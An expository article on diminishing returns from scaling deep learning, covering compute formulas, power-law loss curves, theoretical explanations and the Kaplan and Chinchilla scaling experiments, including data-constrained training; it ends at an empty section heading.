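# Diminishing returns from scaling deep learning and the rising cost of research progress

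## What diminishing returns means for deep learning

Deep learning is the method behind almost all current artificial intelligence. Developers build a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units, and a training procedure adjusts the connections until the network handles many examples well. For most of the past decade, the dependable way to improve a network has been to make it bigger and train it on more examples with more computation.

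In economics, returns diminish when each further unit of input yields a smaller gain than the one before. This describes deep learning, where a developer must usually spend considerably more on each improvement than on the last. Some people conclude that progress will stall, while others think it only requires bigger budgets. Much of this disagreement comes from using "diminishing returns" to mean several different things.

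### Parameters, tokens and training compute

Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. Such a model is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters, most of which each set the strength of one connection in the network. Training adjusts these numbers. Many recent models use only some of their parameters to process any given piece of text, so developers report both a total parameter count and a smaller "active" count. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a policy paper on official registers of AI models, argues that the active count may better indicate what a model can do.

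A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A page of English is several hundred tokens. Different models split text differently, so their token counts are not strictly comparable. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) therefore measures training data in bytes.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. It counts a total amount of work. A chip's speed is a different quantity, FLOP per second, which people confusingly also write as "FLOPs". For a language model with N parameters and D training tokens, Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the standard approximation:

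$$C \approx 6ND$$

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter and token: two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four to calculate from the error how to correct the parameters. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens thus takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The same amount of compute could train a model with 20 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Doubling both parameters and tokens quadruples the compute required.

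The formula covers pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers or actions. Running the finished model also takes computing power, called inference compute, and takes more if the model reasons at length before it answers. Developers can therefore spend money on pretraining, reinforcement learning or inference, and returns may diminish faster in one than another. Pretraining is the easiest to start with because it has a single, natural score.

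### Loss and the power law

That score is the loss. At every point in a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average, over the whole text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08, and one that always gave it one in four would have a loss of about 1.39.

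No language model can reach zero loss. The next word after "the capital of France is" is close to certain, but a writer could continue "she opened the door and saw" in thousands of ways, and no amount of training removes that uncertainty. The loss that remains even for a perfect predictor is the irreducible loss, which *Fast and Simplex* (2025) equates with the entropy of natural text. More compute can lower only the rest, which is called the reducible loss.

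A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as resources grow. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic version:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here L∞ is the floor, A is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. The second term is a power law. Researchers find these values by experiment, and the textbook treats the result as a local empirical model whose slope may differ in other settings.

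Suppose the exponent α is only 0.1, the floor is 1.70, and the reducible loss at the starting budget is 1.00. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10 to the power −0.1, or about 0.79, a cut of about 21%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2 to the power 10, or 1,024, times the compute.

| Compute (multiple of the start) | Reducible loss | Fall since the previous row | Total loss |
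| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | – | 2.70 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 2.49 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 2.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 2.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.10 |

The result is very sensitive to the exponent. Halving the reducible loss would take four times the compute if the exponent were 0.5, and about a million times if it were 0.05.

The factor of 1,024 applies to halving only the part of the loss above the floor. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, arrive at the same factor but apply it to the whole loss, because they start from a formula without a floor. In the example above, no budget could halve the whole loss, since half of 2.70 is 1.35 and the floor is 1.70. Leaving out the floor also lowers the estimated exponent. Someone who calculated it from the total loss in the first two rows would get about 0.034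 instead of 0.1. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that in real fits this omission leads to underestimating the exponent by more than a factor of two.

### Four claims under one name

When people say that scaling has diminishing returns, they may mean any of these:

1. Each extra dollar buys a smaller gain than the one before.
2. Each equal step forward costs a constant multiple of the last.
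3. Gains have reached a plateau, and more input buys almost nothing.
4. Gains are no longer worth their price.

Suppose the starting run in the example costs $1 million and compute has a fixed price. The second million lowers the reducible loss by 0.067, the eleventh by about 0.0075, and the hundred-and-first by about 0.0006, roughly a hundredth of what the second million bought. Each extra dollar therefore buys a smaller improvement. Each 21% cut in the reducible loss also requires ten times the spending, so the first takes the developer from $1 million to $10 million and the second from $10 million to $100 million.

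Under a power law, each equal *percentage* cut in reducible loss requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Equal absolute cuts require larger and larger multiples. Going from 1.0 to 0.9 takes 2.9 times the compute, while going from 0.5 to 0.4 takes 9.3 times. Some test scores instead rise by a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in compute. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that charts make such results look better than they are because the compute axis is logarithmic. The line is straight, but each step to the right takes ten times as much compute as the one before it.

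These diminishing returns are not a plateau. In the example, the tenth tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 21%, just as the first did. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (Dwyer, 2026) reviews the field from the standpoint of researchers with little hardware and still concludes that scale "remains productive". In a plateau, raising compute from 100 to 1,000 would leave the reducible loss near 0.63 instead of lowering it to the 0.50 given by the formula. To detect a plateau, a researcher has to compare the measured loss with the predicted loss. A bend in the curve is not enough evidence, because every power law bends on linear axes.

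The limits of a benchmark can also make returns appear to diminish. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) fits an S-shaped curve to models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, finds that each tenfold increase in compute adds fewer points, and concludes that there is a "scaling wall". But an S-shaped curve flattens at the top whatever data it is fitted to, and scores can't exceed 100%. A model near the maximum score may keep improving in ways the exam doesn't measure.

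The technical literature also uses "diminishing returns", "plateau" and "wall" inconsistently. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses "diminishing returns" for a local plateau. *Scaling over Scaling* (2025) defines a "scaling plateau" as the region where the gain from one more unit of effort falls below the minimum that would justify it. Succi and colleagues use "wall" in a stronger sense, for an exponent that has turned negative, so that more data makes the model worse. They accept that language models have not hit such a wall but still argue that the present course is unsustainable.

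Whether a gain is worth its price depends on what the better model earns or achieves, which the scaling law does not include. Suppose the three runs costing $1 million, $10 million and $100 million produce models worth $3 million, $40 million and $600 million. The largest run is then the best investment, even though it reduced loss the least per dollar. If models with the same losses were instead worth $3 million, $9 million and $20 million, the developer should have stopped after the first.

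The first set of values is more plausible than it may look. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes thresholds below which a model has little use. For example, a model that cannot produce coherent sentences will not power a chatbot, but a modest improvement may change that. Small gains can also compound. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) considers a task of many steps in which any mistake causes the whole task to fail. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138, twice as many. Value does not always grow this way. Digit classifiers passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and Pilz and colleagues observe that further progress there hardly matters.

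Progress per year is also easily confused with progress per dollar. A developer who raises compute tenfold every two years gets a steady 21% cut every two years, so progress per year is constant even though each cut costs ten times as much as the last. Forethought's essay argues that much of the enthusiasm and much of the pessimism about scaling come from looking at only one of these measures.

### Three costs that can move in opposite directions

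Chips and training methods improve over time, so the price of compute is not fixed, as this section has assumed so far. Lu bases an argument on the difference between the operations counted in a scaling law and the money, time and electricity needed to perform them. Halving the reducible loss in the example takes 1,024 times as much compute, which is ten doublings, so a developer could do it on an unchanged budget only after the computation that a dollar buys had doubled ten times.

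Falling prices do not make everything cheaper, though, because "the cost of progress" covers three things. The cost of advancing the frontier is what a developer pays to train a model better than any that exists. The cost of reproducing a capability is what someone pays to match an existing model. The cost of research is what people pay for the many training runs, mostly small and often unsuccessful, that they use to find out which ideas work.

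Suppose the best model costs $100 million to train, and better chips cut the price of computation sixteenfold over the next four years. Anyone with the know-how can then match that model for $6.25 million. Meanwhile, the leading developer has raised its spending sixteenfold, to $1.6 billion. This buys 256 times the original compute, which at an exponent of 0.1 cuts the reducible loss by about 43%. The same improvement in chips has made the old capability cheaper and helped push the frontier further ahead. Pilz and colleagues distinguish between an access effect, in which a given level of performance needs less investment over time, and a performance effect, in which a given investment buys more performance, for rich and poor developers alike.

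Copying a stronger model through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", can be even cheaper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that distillation spreads capabilities quickly but cannot directly advance the state of the art, since it requires a stronger model that someone has already paid to train.

The cost of research experiments could fall or rise. Suppose that researchers in the example first test new ideas in runs that use one hundredth of the frontier model's compute and cost $1 million each. If tests of that original size stay informative, each costs only $62,500 four years later. But some methods may prove useful only in large runs. If tests have to stay at one hundredth of the frontier model's compute, each costs $16 million after the same four years. A university group could afford many more tests at the lower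 price, but probably could not compete at the higher one.

### What each kind of evidence can measure

Theorists can use simplified assumptions about data and models to explain why loss might follow a power law and what determines the exponent. Experimenters can measure the exponent by training many models and changing one thing at a time. They can also check whether loss plateaus within the range they test, which is usually well below the scale of the largest commercial runs.

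Comparisons of published models do reach that scale, but model size, data, methods and later training all change together from one release to the next, and developers disclose little about any of them. Models also often do better on benchmarks than in practical use, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap. Developers can see the loss curves of their largest runs, but they also decide which curves to publish.

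Cost accounts put dollar figures on frontier training runs and experiments. Price series track what buyers pay for a fixed level of performance, so they mainly reflect the cost of reproducing a capability, though prices also depend on competition and profit margins. Economic models can help assess whether further gains are worth paying for, but the results depend heavily on assumptions about future revenue and research productivity. Records of who trains large models and who publishes can show that some groups no longer work at the frontier, but these records alone can't show that cost was the reason.

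## Theory: why gains shrink as models and data grow

Theorists start from assumptions about the data and the learner and work out how much computation a given accuracy requires. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) did this for deep learning in general and concluded that its heavy use of computation follows from its design.

### The fourth-power argument

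They measure error as root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual values. They define performance as the inverse of that error, so halving the error doubles performance. The argument has three steps.

1. Error falls at best in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. Pollsters face the same rule, since halving a poll's margin of error takes four times as many respondents.
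2. Deep networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than training examples. NoisyStudent, a leading image classifier in 2020, had 480 million parameters for 1.2 million images. To keep a network overparameterised, a developer who adds examples must also add parameters.
3. The cost of training is proportional to parameters times examples, as in the formula C ≈ 6ND.

With N parameters and D examples, this gives:

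$$C \propto N D \propto D^2 \propto \left(\frac{1}{\text{error}}\right)^4$$

In theory, halving the error takes four times the examples and four times the parameters, so 16 times the compute. Cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times the compute. In a 2022 revision, Thompson and colleagues call this a lower bound, because real networks may do worse. In their survey of published models, they found that compute rises much more steeply than this as error falls.

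But the power depends on how one measures error. The revision extends the bound to cross-entropy, the loss used for language models. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) point out in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that, close to the best possible prediction, the reducible part of that loss behaves like squared error, so halving the root mean squared error cuts the reducible loss to a quarter. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* derives the same rate for a model that only counts which token follows which, with reducible loss falling as one over the number of tokens. On this measure, the three steps require only four times the compute to halve the reducible loss, a scaling exponent of 0.5. Exponents measured for language models are usually much smaller, so the argument gives a good reason to expect diminishing returns but is too weak to explain why they are so steep.

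### The price of flexibility

The 2020 version of the paper uses a simulation of linear regression to explain why people build overparameterised networks even though they are expensive. Linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of variables, and in this simulation only 10 of the 1,000 candidate variables affect the outcome. Thompson and colleagues compared four models over 1,000 simulated runs per case. An "oracle" model uses the right 10 variables, while an "expert" model uses nine right ones and one wrong one. A flexible model uses all 1,000. A regularised model also uses all 1,000 but applies the lasso, a technique that pushes the weights of unhelpful variables towards zero.

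The table shows how many observations three of the models need to reach the same accuracy. The last column gives a rough estimate of the computation needed, based on the product rule from step 3.

| Model | Parameters | Observations needed | Parameters × observations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | 10 | 15 | 150 |
| Regularised | 1,000 | 175 | 175,000 |
| Flexible | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500,000 |

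Regularisation removes most of the extra demand for data, but much less of the extra computation. The regularised model needs about 12 times as many observations as the oracle and, on this rough count, over 1,000 times as much computation. The 2022 revision drops the simulation but gives a similar figure for computation. According to Thompson and colleagues, a lasso model with 1,000 times as many parameters as it needs takes about 1,000 times as much computation to run.

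The expert model is cheap and learns quickly from a few observations, but it then stops improving altogether because it lacks a variable that matters, which no amount of data can supply. The more flexible regularised model eventually overtakes it. Developers pay for this flexibility when nobody knows in advance which variables matter.

The fourth-power argument also depends on regularisation. In ordinary regression, the error depends on the ratio of parameters to observations, so a model would never improve if both grew in step. With the lasso, the error depends mainly on the number of variables that matter, and the total number adds only a logarithmic factor. Step 2 is compatible with step 1 only if deep networks behave more like the lasso. There is evidence that their training procedure regularises them, but applying the regression results to deep networks still relies on analogy.

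Even the oracle has diminishing returns, because it needs four times as much data to halve its error. But its parameter count stays at 10, so its compute grows with the square of performance instead of the fourth power.

### Explaining the curve by the dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan trace the loss's power law and its small exponent to the intrinsic dimension of the data, d, which is the number of independent ways in which the data vary. A photograph of a face may contain a million pixels, but most of the differences between such photographs come from far fewer factors, such as the pose, the lighting and the shape of the features.

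On this account, a network divides the space of possible inputs into small regions and makes a simple prediction in each. More parameters allow more and smaller regions. Halving the width of the regions takes twice as many of them in one dimension, four times as many in two, and 2 to the power d in d dimensions. If the network fits a flat slope within each region, halving the width cuts its typical miss to a quarter, and the squared miss to a sixteenth. The result is:

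$$L(N) \propto N^{-4/d}$$

Here L is the reducible loss. With four dimensions, using 16 times the parameters cuts this loss to a sixteenth. With 40 dimensions, the exponent is only 0.1, so the same increase cuts the loss by only about a quarter. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extend the idea to data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. A network can predict well for a new input if it has seen a similar one, but in many dimensions even a huge number of examples leaves wide gaps between them.

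The account predicts results well in experiments where researchers control the dimension. Sharma and Kaplan generated data with random "teacher" networks that had between 2 and 19 inputs, trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them, and estimated the dimension d from the distances between the students' internal activations. The exponents were close to 4/d. Results from a small image classifier also fitted the prediction well.

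The formula fit language models less well. The exponent for GPT-type models, about 0.076, implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured 90 or more in a small version of GPT-2. This does not refute their prediction, which was only that the exponent would be *at least* 4/d. Still, a dimension of 90 gives an exponent of only 0.044, and halving the loss would then take millions of times as many parameters, rather than about 9,000 times as many. The measuring method is also unreliable above roughly 20 dimensions, and a single passage of text gave a dimension of only about 7. Bahri and colleagues also found a less clear match on standard image datasets than on artificial data.

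Under the dimension account, if d is large, the power law should hold over many orders of magnitude of model size rather than plateau early. Sharma and Kaplan expect it to end when the data run out or the loss reaches its irreducible floor, or perhaps when further gains require the network to resolve finer dimensions that smaller models could leave unresolved.

### Explaining the curve by the frequency of skills

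Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that prediction breaks down into separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. In their model, a network either has a given skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. If frequency of use falls as a power of a skill's rank, the loss that remains after the network has learned the first n skills falls as a power of n.

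Suppose the most common skill is useful in one passage out of 100, the 10th most common in one out of 10,000, and the 100th in one out of a million. Suppose also that a network needs 1,000 relevant passages to learn each skill, and that each skill it learns lowers the loss by 1 on the passages where it applies.

| Rank of skill | Passages needed to learn it | Fall in average loss from this skill | Loss left in all rarer skills |
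| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.0064 |
| 10 | 10 million | 0.0001 | 0.00095 |
| 100 | 1 billion | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

The 100th skill takes 100 times as much data to learn as the 10th and lowers the average loss by only a hundredth as much. But rare skills greatly outnumber common ones, and the 90 skills learned after the 10th together remove about nine tenths of the remaining loss. A hundredfold increase in data therefore cuts that loss about tenfold, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.5. Language has a smaller exponent, which in this model means that skill frequencies fall off more slowly and rare skills account for more of the remaining loss.

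Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on 500 small logic puzzles that appeared with power-law frequencies. Loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, while the average over all puzzles fell smoothly. The evidence is much weaker for real language models. When they grouped 10,000 of a small model's predictions into likely skills, the group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Most individual tokens also improved gradually as models grew, instead of in one jump. The theory can account for this if most tokens draw on several skills, but they concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

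### How far the explanations go

A power law in the loss is weak evidence that the underlying skills follow a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that small networks similar to language models still showed a power law in the loss when trained on random walks through a random graph, data that contains no power laws. The exponents were about 0.75 for data and 1.03 for parameters, much larger than is usual for language, so the structure of the data may still determine how steep the curve is.

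*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) offers another possible explanation for the curve. A network represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In a simplified model, this interference is inversely proportional to the network's width. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that open-weight language models give a fitted exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1, but cautions that the match does not identify what causes the loss to scale throughout a network.

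*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise prediction for language. The link between two words weakens with the distance between them, and a model can exploit a link only if it stands out from chance. The square-root rule applies here too, because chance fluctuations shrink as one over the square root of the number of tokens. A link half as strong therefore takes four times the data to detect. More data let the model use text from further back, but each extra word helps less. Cagnetta and colleagues measured both rates of decline directly and, without fitting a scaling curve, derived exponents of 0.185 for a collection of simple stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Both agreed well with results from trained networks. At those exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 42 and 136 times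 the data, respectively. However, the tests covered only a few tens of tokens of useful context, and frontier models handle 100,000 or more.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, still lists as unanswered the question of which properties of the data, task or architecture produce the power law.

### Where the fourth-power argument stops applying

Step 2 suits the image classifiers of 2020 better than it suits language models. NoisyStudent had 400 parameters per image. The Pythia language models that Michaud and colleagues analysed had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. That is about 47 tokens per parameter for the largest model and nearly 16,000 for the smallest, so overparameterisation cannot be the reason that such models have to grow with their data.

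A developer could instead keep the model's size fixed and add only data, in which case compute would grow with the square of performance. But Bahri and colleagues find that when examples far outnumber parameters, the loss quickly approaches a limit set by the model's size, and beyond that only a larger model helps. Developers therefore have a reason to increase both model size and data. If they do so in proportion, compute still rises with the square of the data, and the fourth-power result holds, though on a different premise.

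The bound also covers only methods that learn from randomly drawn examples at the square-root rate and add parameters as they go. Thompson and colleagues accept this, since they conclude that further progress will require more efficient deep learning or a move to other kinds of machine learning. Some results suggest that better exponents are possible. Cagnetta and colleagues cite earlier work that beat power-law scaling by selecting training examples carefully. They also mention artificial language-like data on which an older type of network learned from fewer examples than a transformer, the type behind today's language models, but they do not know whether this result holds for real text.

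All these theories describe prediction error, but the same fall in error can matter a lot or very little. The 100th skill in the table lowers the average loss by one millionth, whether that skill is closing an unusual kind of bracket or recognising a dangerous drug interaction. Returns in useful ability therefore need not shrink as fast as returns in loss.

The amount of data needed to learn a rare skill isn't fixed either. It takes a billion passages for the skill to turn up often enough by chance. A developer who knew which skill was missing could collect or commission the 1,000 relevant passages directly, which under the table's assumptions is a millionth of the data. But this only works for skills that someone has thought to ask for. Like the expert model in the regression, the developer would need little data to make progress on what they had included, but would make no further progress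 on what they had left out.

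## Controlled experiments on pretraining

Theory explains why returns diminish, but the best evidence on how fast they diminish comes from controlled experiments. In these experiments, researchers train many models that differ only in size, data or compute, then fit a formula to their final losses. Few groups can afford hundreds of large training runs, so most of these models are small.

### The experiments and their exponents

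In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into samples, each about twice as large as the last, and looked for the best model size for each one. The project used about 50 years of processor time.

In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data once a model had enough examples to do better than guessing. The exponent was about 0.3 for speech and images, 0.13 for translation and only 0.066 for models that predict the next word. Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1. If error had no lower limit above zero, halving it would take about ten times the data for speech and images, and nearly 40,000 times for next-word prediction.

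Better methods lowered the curve without making it steeper. Two different kinds of network had almost the same exponent on word prediction, and a better training algorithm cut the error of character-level models by about 5% at every scale. On the largest samples, results often drifted above the curve, which looked like the start of a plateau, but retuning the training settings usually closed much of the gap. Models of fixed size did level off. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours.

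*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) measured how the loss of transformers changed with parameters, data and compute. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Loss fell as a power law in each factor, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters therefore cut the loss by about 5%. The trends showed no sign of flattening at the upper end, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that they must flatten eventually.

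"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also estimated how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should use more than five times the parameters but less than twice the tokens. Several large models followed this advice over the next two years.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. At DeepMind they trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments they fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes at each. At each budget, loss plotted against model size formed a U shape, since a small model lacks capacity and a large one gets through too little text before the compute runs out. The best model size grew as compute to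 the power 0.49, so parameters and tokens should grow about equally. This came to about 20 tokens per parameter.

DeepMind tested the scaling result from "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as its earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters (70 billion) and was trained on over four times as many tokens (1.4 trillion). It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%.

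### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan and colleagues because of the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for lowering it in every run, whatever the run's length.

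Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that this explained little. They reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed the procedure step by step, using over 900 training runs. The table gives the exponent for the best model size on one of their two datasets.

| Procedure | Exponent |
| --- | --- |
| Kaplan's | 0.84 |
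| Count the compute used by the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Instead, tune the settings for each model size and keep the learning rate constant | 0.50 |

Kaplan's figure was 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size, the amount of text in each training step, lowered it to 0.73. Leaving out the last layer understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models but by about 90% for the smallest. Kaplan's warmup, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises gradually, was so long that small models were still in it when they should have finished training.

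*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. Pearce and Song took the formula fitted to Chinchilla's data, applied it to models as small as Kaplan's and left out the vocabulary parameters. The resulting exponent for model size was 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. When they also left out the floor, as Kaplan and colleagues had done, the exponent for loss against compute fell to just under 0.07. Kaplan's very small exponent therefore comes largely from measuring nearly the same curve at small scale and without a floor, and is not evidence of unusually steep diminishing returns.

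The episode also shows that a trend can fit the data closely and still extrapolate poorly. When Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's procedure, a straight line on logarithmic axes explained 99.9% of the variation in the best model size, but its slope was wrong for larger models.

### What ten times the compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their experiments in one formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

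E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training data. A developer with a fixed amount of compute C = 6ND can afford D = C/(6N) tokens, so the loss depends only on the choice of N:

$$L(N) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

A larger model shrinks the second term and increases the third. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives the condition:

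$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by exactly as much as 1% more tokens. Combining the condition with C = 6ND gives the best model size and amount of data:

$$N^* \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Putting these back into the formula makes both reducible terms fall at the same rate:

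$$L^*(C) = E + K\,C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

K is a constant. The exponent for compute is smaller than either α or β because added compute has to cover increases in both parameters and tokens. If α and β are equal, the compute exponent is half their value.

Hoffmann's constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as a lead Chinchilla author later confirmed. The original paper's error margins were also so narrow that they would have required around 600,000 training runs.

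The table works through both sets of constants, starting from Chinchilla's budget of about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

| | Hoffmann's constants | Besiroglu's refit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irreducible loss E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.339 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.285 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Exponent for compute | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Cut in reducible loss from ten times the compute | 30% | 34% |
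| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |
| Best model at Chinchilla's budget | 41 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | 73 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |
| Total loss at that budget | 1.918 | 1.974 |
| Total loss with ten times the compute | 1.850 | 1.921 |

The refit agrees much better with the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues found by their other methods and used for Chinchilla. Its larger exponent means that each tenfold increase in compute removes a larger share of the loss above the floor, but the floor is also higher, so there is less loss to remove. From Chinchilla's budget, ten times the compute lowers the total loss by 0.067 under the original constants and by 0.053 under the refit. The next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.047 and 0.035, respectively.

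Kaplan's formula predicts the largest improvement of the three at this scale, despite having the smallest exponent. It has no floor, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the whole loss by 11%, compared with about 3% for the other two. An exponent is therefore hard to interpret without its floor.

### When fresh text runs short

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new. If parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 1 trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters about 216 trillion. Chinchilla's own training run repeated some text, covering the main web collection 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times.

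Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues adapted the formula to repeated data in 2023. They replaced the raw numbers of tokens and parameters with "effective" numbers, which, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains, level off as repetitions and excess parameters grow. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the rule for tokens, under which each further pass through the data is worth less than the last and the value declines exponentially. If R is the number of extra passes and R* is a fitted constant, the extra passes are together worth this many passes through fresh text:

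$$R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

Suppose R* is 15. Then four passes in total are worth about 3.7 passes through fresh text, so the developer loses little. Forty passes are worth only about 15, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16.

Newer experiments show that repeating data can make a model worse, and does so sooner in larger models, whereas under this rule repetition only stops helping. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports training models of eight sizes, from 14 million to 2 billion parameters, on the same 1 billion tokens of web text. A second pass remained valuable at every size. The 127-million-parameter model reached its lowest loss after 15.3 passes, and the 2-billion-parameter model after only 3.6. Further passes raised the loss, and after 32 the two largest models were worse than they would have been after one. The three smallest showed no clear rise even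 after 64.

More compute can therefore stop helping if data is scarce. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that allows for this. Let U be the number of unique training examples and D the total number the model sees, counting repeats. The reducible loss then depends on the sum of three terms:

$$h = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + c\,\frac{N^{\gamma}}{U^{\delta}}$$

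The first two are like Chinchilla's terms for size and training. The third stands for overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. With unlimited compute, a developer can repeat the data until the second term vanishes. The best model size is then the one that balances the first and third terms:

$$N_{\text{best}} \propto U^{\delta/(\alpha+\gamma)}$$

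This expression does not include compute. Once a model reaches this size, a larger one does worse however long it trains, and only more unique data raises the limit. A developer who cannot get more data therefore faces a true plateau.

The evidence is weaker for language models than for small image classifiers, where Bryant and Liu saw the effect clearly. The best network for 60,000 handwritten digits had about 250,000 parameters. Their formula predicted results at higher compute or with more data better than five rivals in 16 of 18 tests, but one of the two failures was on the highest-compute runs of their own small language models. They also reanalysed five published sets of language-model results, of which only Muennighoff's involved repeated data.

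The limit also depends on the training method. A developer with spare compute can add passes over the data, add parameters, or change the regularisation, which reduces overfitting. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* treats regularisation as one of the main choices when data is scarce.

Better data can reduce the number of tokens a model needs. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work on DeepSeek's models in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality text. Synthetic data, which is text generated by a model, could add to the supply. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that synthetic data can broaden what the training data covers but can also amplify the generating model's biases if developers filter it badly. A trillion synthetic tokens may therefore be much more or much less useful than a trillion tokens of web text, and a scaling law that counts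 only tokens does not account for this difference.

### Beyond the tested range

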